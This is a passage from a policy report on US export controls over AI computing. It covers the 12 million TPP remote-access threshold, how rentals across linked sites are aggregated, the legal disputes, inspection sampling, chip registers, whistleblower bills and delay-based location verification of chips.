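BIS did not translate 12 million TPP into hardware, so National Law Review did:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack (72 B200s) | 2,592,000 | 5 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack (72 B300s) | 3,888,000 | 4 |

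The number of units is the threshold divided by the TPP of one unit, rounded up. For the H100, 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 is just under 758. Four GB200 racks provide about 10.4 million TPP, and a fifth brings the total to nearly 13 million.

This is a low limit for an industry that builds data centres with tens of thousands of chips. The 758 H100s would fit in 95 servers and draw about one megawatt, a tenth of the level at which BIS's 2025 guidance recommended extra scrutiny. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence.

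It is also low compared with what it takes to train the largest AI models. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 758 H100s would perform about 2.3 × 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Public estimates of the computation used to train GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, are about nine times that. A Chinese tenant just below the limit could still adapt an existing model or run one for many users.

#### Adding up two sites

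The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which are separate sites networked, even if only digitally, so that they can share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. An operator therefore can't avoid the threshold just by splitting a tenant's chips between buildings.

Suppose the Singaporean subsidiary of a Beijing company rents 400 H100s at one Malaysian site and three GB200 racks at another:

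- First site: 400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP
- Second site: 3 × 2,592,000 = 7,776,000 TPP
- Both sites: 14,108,800 TPP

Neither site exceeds the limit alone, but together they exceed it by about 2.1 million. If the operator runs them as a single pool, it needs a licence. The sites would probably not count as linked if they shared only an owner and a billing department. Morrison Foerster suggests that operators consider keeping the capacity for D:5 and Macau customers separate from the rest.

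#### One tenant or all of them?

Lawyers describe the count differently. Katten advises operators to track each customer group against the limit, which suggests a separate allowance for each. WilmerHale describes counting the access that covered companies receive, which suggests adding them together. If ten unrelated Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s, each is far below the threshold, but their total is 15.8 million TPP. A cautious operator would track both figures until BIS clarifies the point. Morrison Foerster expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be important topics in public comments.

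The threshold also does not account for rental time, because TPP measures how fast chips can work, not how much computing they do. A tenant that rents 700 H100s for a year gets 255,500 chip-days of computing and stays below the limit, while one that rents 800 for a day gets 800 chip-days and exceeds it. The limit is simple to check before a rental begins, but it is a poor guide to how large a model someone could train.

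### Did the 2023 rule already cover rental?

BIS claims that some of these rentals already needed a licence under § 744.23(a)(3), an older control on chips "for an entity" that is a D:5 or Macau company. CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) dates this control to 17 November 2023.

BIS now argues that those words cover a server sold to an unrelated Malaysian data centre if a Chinese company directly or indirectly bought the server, or if a Chinese company was the only or main remote user, with more than 50% of the data centre's total computing power.

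The 50% test and the new threshold can give opposite results. In these examples a data centre orders H100s and its supplier knows that one Chinese company will rent the stated number:

| H100s in the data centre | Rented to the Chinese company | Share | TPP rented | New § 744.24 | 2023 control, as BIS reads it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 120 | 60% | 1.9 million | No licence | Licence |
| 1,200 | 800 | 67% | 12.7 million | Licence | Licence |
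| 10,000 | 700 | 7% | 11.1 million | No licence | No licence |
| 10,000 | 3,000 | 30% | 47.5 million | Licence | No licence |

A small data centre with one large Chinese tenant can therefore need a licence even if the rental is far below 12 million TPP. A large operator can stay under 50% by adding other customers, but this does not help under § 744.24.

There is a reasonable argument for BIS's reading. If a company builds a data centre to serve a single Chinese tenant, it is natural to say that the servers are "for" that tenant. BIS is also regulating the shipment of the servers here, not the rental.

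The objections are stronger when BIS applies this reading to the past. BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity was not subject to the EAR. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) concludes that before the new rule, American export controls did not stop data centres from giving restricted countries remote access. WilmerHale notes that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it needed the extra authority. The 2023 control contained no 50% test. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable".

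A court might well agree with the lawyers about old shipments. In *Kisor v. Wilkie* (2019), the US Supreme Court held that judges should not defer to an agency's new reading of its own rule if that reading unfairly surprises the people who have to follow the rule. BIS would also have to prove that the exporter knew who would use the chips. But Congress exempted export controls from most of the usual court challenges to agency rules, so a court may not rule on the question until BIS tries to penalise somebody.

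BIS has called for voluntary disclosure, including from suppliers of firms such as Megaspeed, which rented servers to Chinese customers. Disclosure usually reduces a BIS penalty, but these suppliers might confess to something that was legal. Katten recommends talking to a lawyer before disclosing.

The new section raises a separate question about legal authority, because nothing is shipped when a tenant logs in to servers that arrived years ago. WilmerHale doubts whether the existing statute lets BIS require a license for the service itself. The Remote Access Security Act would largely settle this if it became law.

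### Resellers, new owners and split workloads

#### Resellers

A data centre may have only one direct customer while hundreds of companies use its chips. Suppose a Singaporean reseller rents 2,000 H100s and sublets 900 to a Chinese developer. The data centre's identity check could correctly identify the reseller as Singaporean, and the developer would still have access to 14.2 million TPP. Section 744.24 covers indirect access, so Legal 500's *Why BIS’s New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026) advises companies to ask who ultimately benefits from the computing as well as who signed the contract.

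The data centre operator could forbid subletting, but resellers serve many small firms that a large operator would not deal with directly. The operator could instead require each reseller to identify its customers and accept audits. Katten recommends contract terms that let the operator suspend or end the service. These terms are more useful for rental than for sales, because an operator can cut off a tenant in seconds, while a seller has to recover a diverted server from another country.

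Several resellers may operate between the chips and their user. Kharon's *Managing Export Controls Compliance Across Advanced Technology Sectors* describes Chinese procurement records that Reuters reviewed in November 2026. They show a military-linked university, which is on the US Entity List, renting AI computing from Chinese firms. Kharon, which sells screening services, does not say where the chips were. If they were abroad, the foreign operator would probably have seen only a Chinese firm as its customer. The university's own purchasing notices were better evidence of who was using the chips.

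#### Changing ownership

A Chinese company can buy a tenant the day after the tenant passes its first check. The operator could repeat the ownership search every month, but it could still take up to a month to discover a sale. It could also require tenants to report a change of owner in advance, and use its own searches to catch tenants that don't.

Moving the headquarters is harder to deal with. A Chinese start-up might set up a parent company in Singapore and move its executives there while its engineers stay in Beijing. BIS's summary of § 744.24 focuses on where a company and its ultimate parent have their headquarters, so a genuine move could take the start-up outside the rule. But the note on customer checks also mentions control, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as covering companies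 that are merely located in China or under Chinese ownership or control. BIS needs to settle which companies the rule covers, because operators can't screen tenants reliably without knowing that.

#### Several providers

The easiest way to avoid the threshold is to rent from several unrelated companies. A Chinese developer could rent 700 H100s from each of three providers and have 33.2 million TPP, while each provider truthfully reported 11.1 million. The rule adds up the computing power of linked data centres, but these providers don't link theirs. Even if the tenant's software linked them closely enough to count, no provider would know about the tenant's other rentals.

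Splitting the work can slow training, because chips that train a model together have to exchange results constantly, and connections between distant buildings are much slower than those inside one. This is becoming less of an obstacle. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published DiLoCo, a training method that needed about 500 times less communication between groups of chips in their tests. Serving a finished model is easier to divide than training, because each provider can answer different users.

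Someone would have to add up each tenant's rentals across providers, much as investigators added up the shipments under the Russian oak permit. BIS could require every provider to report tenants from D:5 countries and Macau that rent more than, say, 100 H100s. BIS could then connect the three rentals if the developer used its real name, but not if it used three front companies, which would look like separate small tenants.

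### Privacy and commercial secrecy

A cloud company's usage records are even more sensitive than its customer list. A competitor that saw a customer's use jump from 200 chips to 5,000 could guess that the customer was about to train a new model.

The records also contain personal information about directors, owners and staff. A European operator needs a legal basis under data-protection law before sending it to the United States, and a request from a foreign agency is not automatically enough. If the law prevents the operator from answering, the operator counts as "unable" to provide the information, and this raises the same red flag for the supplier as hiding a Chinese tenant would.

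Operators can reduce the conflict by separating the records. The data centre could keep names and personal details and give the supplier only each large tenant's peak TPP, the country of its ultimate parent and the date of the last check. BIS could ask for the full record when it has a specific concern. But the regulation requires "sufficient" information without defining the term, and a supplier that fears a penalty may demand more than it needs.

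None of this requires anyone to read the tenant's data or code. The operator can count the chips a tenant uses without knowing what they calculate. The operator would need much more information to confirm that a tenant runs only a recommender system, and a retailer may be unwilling to show an outsider how it ranks its products. For the recommender-system exclusion, BIS has to choose between a weaker check and a more intrusive one.

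### What an operator's records can show

Shipping papers can help to establish that a server reached a data centre, but they can't show who logged in afterwards. The operator creates other records in the course of its business:

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Who opened the account, who owns the company, which staff may log in | Nominee owners; logins passed to somebody else |
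| Billing | Who pays, how many chip-hours the tenant bought each month | Payments through a third party; short peaks |
| Usage | How many chips ran at once, at what times, and the network addresses of the logins | The purpose of the work; users who hide their location |

Registration, billing and login records are most useful together. A tenant may have Singaporean registration papers, but if a company in Hong Kong pays its bills and most of its staff log in from Hangzhou, the operator should ask why. Login locations alone don't prove where a user is based, because an engineer may be travelling in China, or a user in China may connect through a server in Singapore.

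Judging by billing records alone, a tenant can appear to be below the limit of 758 chips when its peak use was above it. Suppose a tenant is billed for 288,000 H100-hours in a 30-day month. That is an average of 400 chips over the month's 720 hours. But the tenant would get the same bill if it used 1,000 chips for 12 days and none for the other 18, and only the usage record would show that peak.

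An operator can prevent this by capping each account. For a tenant with a Chinese parent, it could automatically refuse any request that would take the tenant's use across all linked sites above 757 H100s. The cap would be lower if other Chinese tenants count towards the same total.

Usage patterns also give the operator some idea of what the tenant is doing. Hundreds of chips that run at full load for weeks and exchange large amounts of data are probably training a model. Demand that rises and falls during the day suggests that the tenant is serving a model to users. The operator can't tell from either pattern whether the model is for a customer in China, so it still has to ask the tenant.

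Computers create usage records automatically, so the records are harder to fabricate than a signed form. But they are stored on the operator's own systems, and the operator can edit or delete them to hide a tenant. Bank records and the electricity supplier's meter readings would be harder for it to change. For example, an operator that invented a Singaporean tenant would also need bank records showing payments from that tenant.

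Even accurate records may arrive too late. If an operator discovers a hidden Chinese tenant after three months, it can close the account and will still have all its chips, but by then the tenant may have finished training its model and downloaded a copy.

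## Inspections, serial-number registers and audits

An operator can alter its usage records and a smuggler can forge a lease, but faking a working server in front of an inspector would be harder. BIS calls its own visits end-use checks. In a *pre-licence check*, an official visits the buyer before BIS decides whether to approve an export, to find out whether the company is genuine. In a *post-shipment verification*, an official visits after the goods arrive, to check whether they are at the location listed in the papers.

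### From selection to report

The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (2026), which examined controls on exports to Russia and Belarus, describes five steps:

1. A BIS specialist searches shipping records, licences and intelligence reports for risky shipments, and asks a supervisor to approve a check.
2. The specialist notifies the foreign government, the company or both. The official who will make the visit arranges it with the US embassy and the host government.
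3. The official goes to the site, looks for the goods, asks how the company uses them and collects evidence such as photographs and invoices.
4. The official writes a trip report and recommends a rating. The specialist enters the result in BIS's case system, and a supervisor decides the final rating.
5. If the result is bad, the specialist puts the company on an internal watch list, so that BIS examines its future licence applications more closely.

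Each check receives one of three ratings. "Favorable" means the company is using the goods as the rules and any licence allow. "Unfavorable" means the official saw signs of a breach, and the specialist must open an investigative lead. "Unverified" means the official could not complete the check, for example because nobody could find the company. BIS can then add the company to its public Unverified List to warn exporters about it.

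Export control officers, who are BIS staff based at American embassies and consulates, make most of the visits. Under the Sentinel Program, special agents also fly from the United States to countries that no officer covers. None of them has police powers abroad, so they depend on the host government's permission and the company's cooperation. Singaporean police took part in the 2025 visit to Megaspeed, for instance, and in China, Commerce Ministry officials accompany the American officer.

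Asking for consent also gives a dishonest company time to prepare, as with the alleged replicas in the Supermicro case, and a government can delay the check. In October 2022 BIS announced that it would start the process of adding a company to the Unverified List if a government prevented a check for 60 days, and to the Entity List after another 60 days. Checks in China and Hong Kong rose from 62 in the fiscal year that ended in September 2022 to 238 in the next. The threat probably helped, although China also lifted its pandemic restrictions that winter.

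### How much BIS can inspect

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Annual Report to Congress* for the 2025 fiscal year counts 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries, only 54 of which took place before shipment. These figures cover every kind of controlled export, and BIS gives no separate figure for AI chips.

Export control officers made about 88% of the checks. BIS had 12 of these officers abroad in June 2025, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). If that number held all year, each officer averaged about 135 visits, or more than two a week. At that pace, an officer can confirm that a company exists and look at a few machines, but can't spend several days in one data centre.

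BIS has since grown and is seeking to grow much more. The enforcement figures in the table below come from *FY27 BIS Budget*, the July testimony of the agency's head (Kessler, 2026). The agency-wide budget comes from Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*.

| | Fiscal year 2026 | Requested for 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | $235 million | $450 million |
| Enforcement budget | $122 million | $301 million |
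| Enforcement positions | 299 | 669 |
| Enforcement officials abroad | 25 | 65 |

The right-hand column shows what BIS requested, and Congress has previously given the agency less than it asked for. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) requested $303 million for 2026. The 25 officials abroad may also include posts that BIS has not yet filled.

More officers would produce more leads for agents to follow up. In its 2026 submission, BIS put the average agent's workload at 26 cases and 19 leads. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress that new agents would pay for themselves through fines, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). The $252 million penalty against Applied Materials alone was about twice the year's enforcement budget. But Applied Materials is a large company with assets in the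 United States, and an agent who spends two years investigating a shell company in Kuala Lumpur may collect nothing.

BIS is constrained by its staff planning as well as its budget. GAO, the audit office of Congress, found that the agency had no long-term plan for the staff it needs, even though its funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024.

#### Checks that nobody finished

A second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), looked at post-shipment checks in China and Hong Kong. In fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 shipments for a check out of nearly 1.8 million exports, or about one in 10,000. In response to the same criticism in the Russia audit, BIS said that most American exports are outside its jurisdiction or carry little risk, which is a fair objection. The share of AI-chip shipments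 that BIS checks would be a better measure, but neither audit includes it.

BIS's follow-up is harder to defend, because 99 of the 642 checks it approved in China and Hong Kong over five years were still open when the auditors looked. Nobody had carried out 23 of them, and specialists had left the other 76 open past BIS's deadlines of five or ten days, half of them for more than a year. The delays kept 13 sets of Chinese companies with bad results off the watch list. BIS's managers learned of the backlog from the auditors, because the case system cannot send reminders. BIS disputes that its enforcement was inadequate overall but accepted both of the audit's recommendations.

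The Russia audit also found problems with selection. One specialist searched the previous 12 months of shipments and another the previous five years. Most specialists did not mention using BIS's own targeting guidelines, and one did not know them.

BIS defends its targeting by noting that nearly 20% of these Russia-related checks had a bad result (38 unfavourable and 94 unverified, out of 676). This suggests that the specialists can recognise a doubtful company. It can't show how much diversion they miss, because they chose the companies for looking suspicious. BIS would have to visit some companies at random to find that out. The auditors asked BIS to calculate how many high-risk shipments it should check, but BIS refused, arguing that a target would make officers rush.

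### A register of chips

A chip register is a database that links each chip's serial number to an owner and a site. Owners must update it whenever a chip changes owner or moves. An inspector who finds 1,500 servers in a data centre would use the register to check whether there should be 2,000.

The manufacturer would enter each chip's serial number and first buyer in the register before the chip leaves the factory. At each sale, the seller would name the buyer, and the buyer would confirm the purchase and give the address where the chip will run. An owner that scrapped a chip would have to prove it, perhaps by returning the chip to the manufacturer. Otherwise, a smuggler could report every diverted chip as scrapped.

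The register would expose conflicting claims to the same chip but not a sale the owner keeps secret. Finding such a sale requires an inspection, so most proposals combine a register with inspections.

In his 2023 paper on verifying limits on AI training, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?*, Yonadav Shavit suggested a directory of chip owners and random inspections of the chips. That October, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald applied the idea to export controls in a CNAS working paper, *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China*, proposing that BIS register exported chips and inspect random samples of them. Writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy the same month, Grunewald and Michael Aird ranked a register, a bigger BIS budget and stricter due diligence by exporters among the most promising measures against smuggling. In 2024 Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues proposed an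 international register to which manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer.

The monthly reports under the Remote Access Rule appear to be the closest any government has come to adopting a serial-number register, but they omit serial numbers and cover only shipments exempt from the new licence requirement. Malaysia's planned disclosure law would provide a count of the chips in data centres, but an inspector could not use that count to tell a registered chip from a borrowed one.

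Congress could go further through the Chip Security Act. The bill is mainly about remote location tests, but as introduced in May 2025 it would also let the Commerce Secretary monitor chips after export and collect data from exporters, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. BIS could use those powers to build a register. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill in March 2026.

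#### Objections to a register

A register that started in 2027 would at first be missing millions of AI chips that companies have already bought. Manufacturers' sales and warranty records could help add some of them, but the owner on record may have sold the chip years ago. The number of missing chips would fall as companies replaced old chips with new, registered ones.

Foreign owners also have little reason to report to the US government. BIS could make registration a condition of each licence, and manufacturers could refuse repairs or software updates for unregistered chips. Refusing support would put pressure on a data centre that needs it, but less on a smuggler's customer who already operates without it.

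The register would be sensitive because it would show how much computing power every company owns and where it is. Thieves and foreign intelligence services would want it. Companies might accept a register that shows inspectors only the entries for the site they are visiting.

### How many machines to check

An inspector with a list does not have to check every machine. Suppose that a data centre has registered 2,000 servers and has secretly sold 200 of them. The inspector picks 30 serial numbers at random and asks to see those servers. The chance that the first one is present is 1,800 out of 2,000. If it is there, the chance that the second is also present is 1,799 out of 1,999, and so on:

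chance of finding no gap = (1,800 ÷ 2,000) × (1,799 ÷ 1,999) × … × (1,771 ÷ 1,971) ≈ 4%

The inspector therefore has a 96% chance of finding at least one gap. A quick estimate of the chance of missing every gap is the share of servers still present raised to the power of the number of checks, which here is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

The same calculation gives much worse results if fewer servers have gone:

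| Missing from 2,000 | Chance that 30 checks find a gap | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 200 (10%) | 96% | about 30 |
| 100 (5%) | 79% | about 60 |
| 20 (1%) | 26% | about 280 |
| 2 (0.1%) | 3% | about 1,550 |

If each check takes five minutes, 30 checks take two and a half hours and 280 take about three working days. A short visit is enough to catch an operator that has sold a large part of its stock. In the Keelung case, where prosecutors allege that 74 of 130 servers had entered China, five random checks would have found a missing server about 99% of the time, if nobody had filled the racks with borrowed machines. But a short visit would probably miss an operator that had sold only 1% of 2,000 servers, which would contain 160 H100s worth about $6 million.

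The number of checks needed hardly depends on the size of the data centre. Even among 20,000 servers, thirty checks find a 10% gap about 96% of the time, so large sites need less inspection work per machine.

If all 30 sampled servers are present, the inspector can be fairly confident that fewer than about 10% of the total are missing, but not that none are. If the same 20 servers stayed missing, checking a fresh random sample of 30 every quarter would raise the chance of finding a gap from 26% on a single visit to about 70% over a year.

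BIS can sample buildings in the same way. If 20 of 200 data centres had sold all their chips, visits to 30 chosen at random would find at least one of the 20 about 97% of the time, and inspectors would need to check only a handful of servers at each. To detect small thefts from many sites, BIS would need to visit fewer buildings but check more machines in each. BIS can't know in advance which pattern it faces, so it would need some visits of both kinds.

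#### What makes the arithmetic valid

The percentages assume that the inspector chooses the machines at random from the register. If the operator chooses them, or shows the inspector only one hall, it can always pick 30 servers that are present. The inspector should draw the sample after arriving, and nobody should be able to move servers into the building before the check ends. If an operator has two sites, inspectors may have to visit both on the same day so that it can't show the same machines twice.

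They also assume that the inspector can recognise a registered machine. Because anyone can move a sticker, the inspector should start the server and read each accelerator's serial number through software. An operator could tamper with the software too, but Nvidia's H100 and later data-centre chips contain a secret key from the factory. The inspector can send the chip a random number, which it signs with that key, and check the signature against the manufacturer's records. The inspector should disconnect the server from the network first so that a chip elsewhere, such as in Shenzhen, can't provide the signature.

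A short test calculation would then show whether the accelerator works at its proper speed. Such a test would have exposed non-working replicas like those alleged in the Supermicro case.

A missing server isn't proof of smuggling, because a large data centre usually has a few servers away for repair and the operator may have been slow to update the register. The inspector should ask for the repair record and confirm it with the workshop. An operator that doesn't know which serial numbers the inspector will draw can't easily arrange in advance for a workshop to back up a false record.

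### Who should inspect

BIS doesn't have to carry out every inspection itself. Other inspectors may gain access to sites more easily, but some have reasons to overlook what they find.

| Inspector | Access | Independence | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIS officer | Needs the host government's consent; can threaten to blacklist a company that refuses | No stake in the sale | American taxpayers |
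| Host-government inspector | Can have a legal right to enter without notice | May want to protect local data-centre investment | Local taxpayers |
| Independent auditor | Depends on the sales contract | Depends on who hires and pays the auditor | Usually the seller or the buyer |
| Seller's own staff | Depends on the sales contract; repair visits give extra chances to look | Wants the next order | The seller |

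Sellers' own audits of their distributors are often shallow. Huneke, Rademacher and Williams (2025), in *3rd-Party Audit Tactics To Improve Export Control Compliance*, report that companies frequently only read a distributor's documents or rely on a questionnaire that the distributor fills in about itself. They cite a Senate subcommittee's finding that some chip manufacturers do no routine export-control audits of their distributors. The three sell legal and investigative services, so they have an interest in more thorough audits, but their suggestions are sensible. These include comparing a distributor's invoices with the customers and products in its compliance declarations, and interviewing accounting and logistics staff, who may know about odd payments or routes that the sales team never mentions.

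An outside auditor is not necessarily stricter. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), by Esther Duflo and colleagues, describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories. For about half of them, chosen at random, the researchers randomly assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other staff to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

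Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, when 59% actually did. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories they audited cut their pollution.

Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Brian Mayhew and Joel Pike (2004) isolated part of this effect in a laboratory study. In their simulated market, auditors compromised their independence less often when investors instead of managers had the power to hire and fire them.

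A chip-audit scheme could copy the Gujarat design. Each seller would pay a fee per server into a fund, and BIS or the host government would choose the auditor and send a second team to recheck a random share of sites. The seller would still pay for the audit but couldn't look for the kind of "friendly" auditor that prosecutors describe in the Supermicro case. The recheck would have to come within weeks, because a company that exists only to divert chips, unlike a factory in Gujarat, may close before the second team arrives.

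Auditors who work under contract can enter places that BIS can't, unless the buyer refuses. A refusal is itself a warning sign, and the seller can respond by stopping the supply of parts and new servers. Government inspectors are still needed when the seller is part of the scheme. CSIS recommends stationing more BIS staff in transshipment hubs, where they could also work with local customs officers.

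### Insiders

Large diversions involve many people. Fang (2026) reports in *Senate Passes Legislation to Create Whistleblower Program to Stop Smuggling* that prosecutors allege one of the Americans in the Thai front company case ordered 750 servers worth about $170 million. An order that size involves salespeople, accountants, warehouse staff and freight agents. Any of them might notice that the servers never reached a data centre, and could tell an inspector which building to visit and when.

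The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would pay informants. BIS would have to open a secure website for reports within 120 days of the bill becoming law, according to *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate*. It would have to begin a formal investigation of a credible report within 60 days and update the informant every 30 days. Someone whose original information led to a fine would receive between 10% and 30% of the money collected. On a fine the size of Applied Materials', that would be between $25 million and $76 million. The bill would provide confidentiality and forbid employers to sack or harass people who report lawfully. Federal employees could not claim an award for reports made as part of their jobs, and neither could anyone linked to terrorism or on a sanctions list.

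A reward of that size could well persuade an employee of a large manufacturer. It is less attractive to a warehouse worker in Malaysia, who would have little protection under American employment law and whose employer may have no money left to pay a fine. An award based on the value of the recovered chips would suit such cases better. The 60-day deadline would also add to the workload of agents who already have dozens of cases and leads each, so the programme needs some of the extra staff that BIS has requested.

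The Senate passed the bill without objection on 20 May 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved a House version on 22 April, but no vote by the full House on either version has been reported. Like the Remote Access Security Act, the bill will lapse if Congress does not pass it by early January 2027.

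## Location checks on chips, and how the methods compare

An inspector can confirm where a server is only at the time of the visit. Delay-based location verification can show roughly where a chip is every day without a visit, as long as the chip is switched on and connected to the internet. Computers at known places send the chip messages and measure how long it takes to answer.

In 2024 *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), compared delay measurements with alternatives such as GPS. GPS can be accurate to within a few metres, whereas delay measurements are accurate to within 10 to 1,000 km. IAPS still preferred delay measurements for AI chips. A GPS receiver calculates and reports its own position, so the person checking has to trust the device, but a server that measures a delay relies on its own clock. GPS signals are also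 too weak to get through the walls of a data centre, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

### From a reply time to a distance

Engineers call the computers at known places landmark servers, or landmarks. A check has five steps:

1. A landmark sends the chip a random number and starts a clock. Nobody can prepare the answer in advance, because nobody knows the number.
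2. The chip signs the number with its factory key, as it would for an inspector on site. Most AI chips can't use a network by themselves, so an ordinary processor in the same server passes the messages on.
3. The landmark receives the reply, stops the clock and checks the signature to confirm which chip answered.
4. It converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could be.
5. Other landmarks do the same. Each result draws a circle on the map, and the chip must be somewhere inside all of them.

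No signal travels faster than light, and the message has to go there and back, so:

greatest distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2

Light covers about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum. If a chip responds to a server in Singapore in 10 milliseconds (0.01 seconds), it is at most 300,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,500 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is more than 1,900 km from Singapore and the mainland is further, so the chip is in neither place.

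In practice the chip is probably much closer. Light in glass fibre travels at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, which would reduce the limit to 1,000 km. The vacuum figure is safer as evidence because it holds no matter what equipment carried the signal.

The same calculation leaves much less margin near a border. Taiwan's main island is about 130 km from the Chinese mainland at the nearest point. A landmark on that part of Taiwan's coast could rule out the mainland only if the reply arrived in less than 0.9 milliseconds, so the chip would have to be close to the landmark and have a very direct connection to it.

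### When the reply is slow or missing

A quick reply proves that the chip is near the landmark, but a slow one proves very little. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes round-trip time as "one-sided evidence" for this reason. Suppose a chip in Kuala Lumpur takes 40 milliseconds to answer the landmark server in Singapore. That reply shows only that the chip is within 6,000 km of the server, a range that includes Beijing. A chip at its documented location can still reply this slowly, because internet traffic often takes an indirect route and congestion adds delay, as *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains.

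An unsigned technical plan with the same title as the IAPS paper, *Location Verification for AI Chips*, suggests ways to reduce the problem. Each landmark should measure the delay about 20 times and use the shortest result, since congestion can only delay a reply. The landmarks should be close to the main data centres, on networks that connect directly to the chip owners' internet providers. They should also regularly measure the delays between one another. Because the distances between landmarks are known, these measurements show how delay relates to distance in that region, so the system can draw smaller circles than the speed of light alone would allow. But the smaller circles depend on statistics about the local network. They are good enough to start an inquiry, but the speed-of-light limit is better evidence in court.

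A chip that doesn't respond to a location check could be in a repair shop, behind a firewall, or in a data centre that its owner deliberately keeps offline, or it could have been smuggled to Shenzhen. Someone therefore has to ask the owner where it is and check the answer. IAPS considers it suspicious if a chip that used to report its location stops doing so. A sudden, lasting change in a chip's usual response delay is also worth investigating, although a new internet connection could be the cause.

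The check therefore works best on chips that stay online. It forces a smuggler's customer to keep the chips disconnected from the landmarks for as long as they run, but it doesn't physically prevent the customer from using them.

### Trackers on crates

Location checks also don't work on new chips between the factory and the data centre, because the chips are not plugged in. Investigators can cover part of this gap with shipment trackers. In August 2025 Reuters reported that American authorities had secretly placed trackers in some shipments of AI servers that they thought might be diverted to China, mostly in the packaging and sometimes inside the servers.

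A shipment tracker has its own battery and reports its position, so it works on a lorry or in a warehouse. But if the tracker is in the packaging and workers unpack the servers in Kuala Lumpur, it may stay there in an empty box while the servers fly to Hong Kong. Even if the tracker reaches Shenzhen, investigators have to show that the chips arrived with it. Trackers are therefore most useful for following a shipment that investigators already suspect, and they can't provide a lasting record of where each chip is.

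### Trials and Nvidia's software

Researchers have demonstrated delay-based verification on Nvidia's H100. Transformer reports that the landmarks ran on Google Cloud Run, an ordinary commercial service, but does not give a measured accuracy. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, call the prototype "rudimentary".

*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* does report accuracy for two other Nvidia chips. With 167 landmarks, the researchers placed a V100, an older model, within 270 km of its declared site. They located a B200 to within 44 km, in a region where landmarks were closer together. They recognised each chip by small differences in how quickly its circuits respond rather than by a stored key. In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel also used hardware differences to identify chips, and were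 correct up to 100% of the time in small tests.

Other accuracy figures come from research on ordinary networks. The unsigned plan cites a 2022 study by Katharina Kohls and Claudia Diaz that achieved a median error under 100 km using 80 landmarks in Europe. Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median of about 60 miles (just under 100 km). The most precise figure, about 20 miles (32 km) at best, comes from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, as reported in Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026).

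A location check with an error of 100 km can distinguish Kuala Lumpur from anywhere in China, but not Singapore from Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait, which has many new data centres. Moving a server from Singapore to Johor is a reexport and can require a licence, but the check would probably miss it.

#### Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, in 2025. According to Wccftech, the first version was optional and showed the country where each chip was running. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the tool became generally available in May 2026. An open-source program on the server reads data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service Nvidia runs. The tool works with the H100's generation and the two after it, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but provides cryptographic proof of a chip's identity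 only for the two newer ones. The H100 demonstration suggests that the lack of proof for the older generation is a limit of the product rather than the chip.

On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require its Fleet Intelligence tool for "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Operators will use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. The software is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

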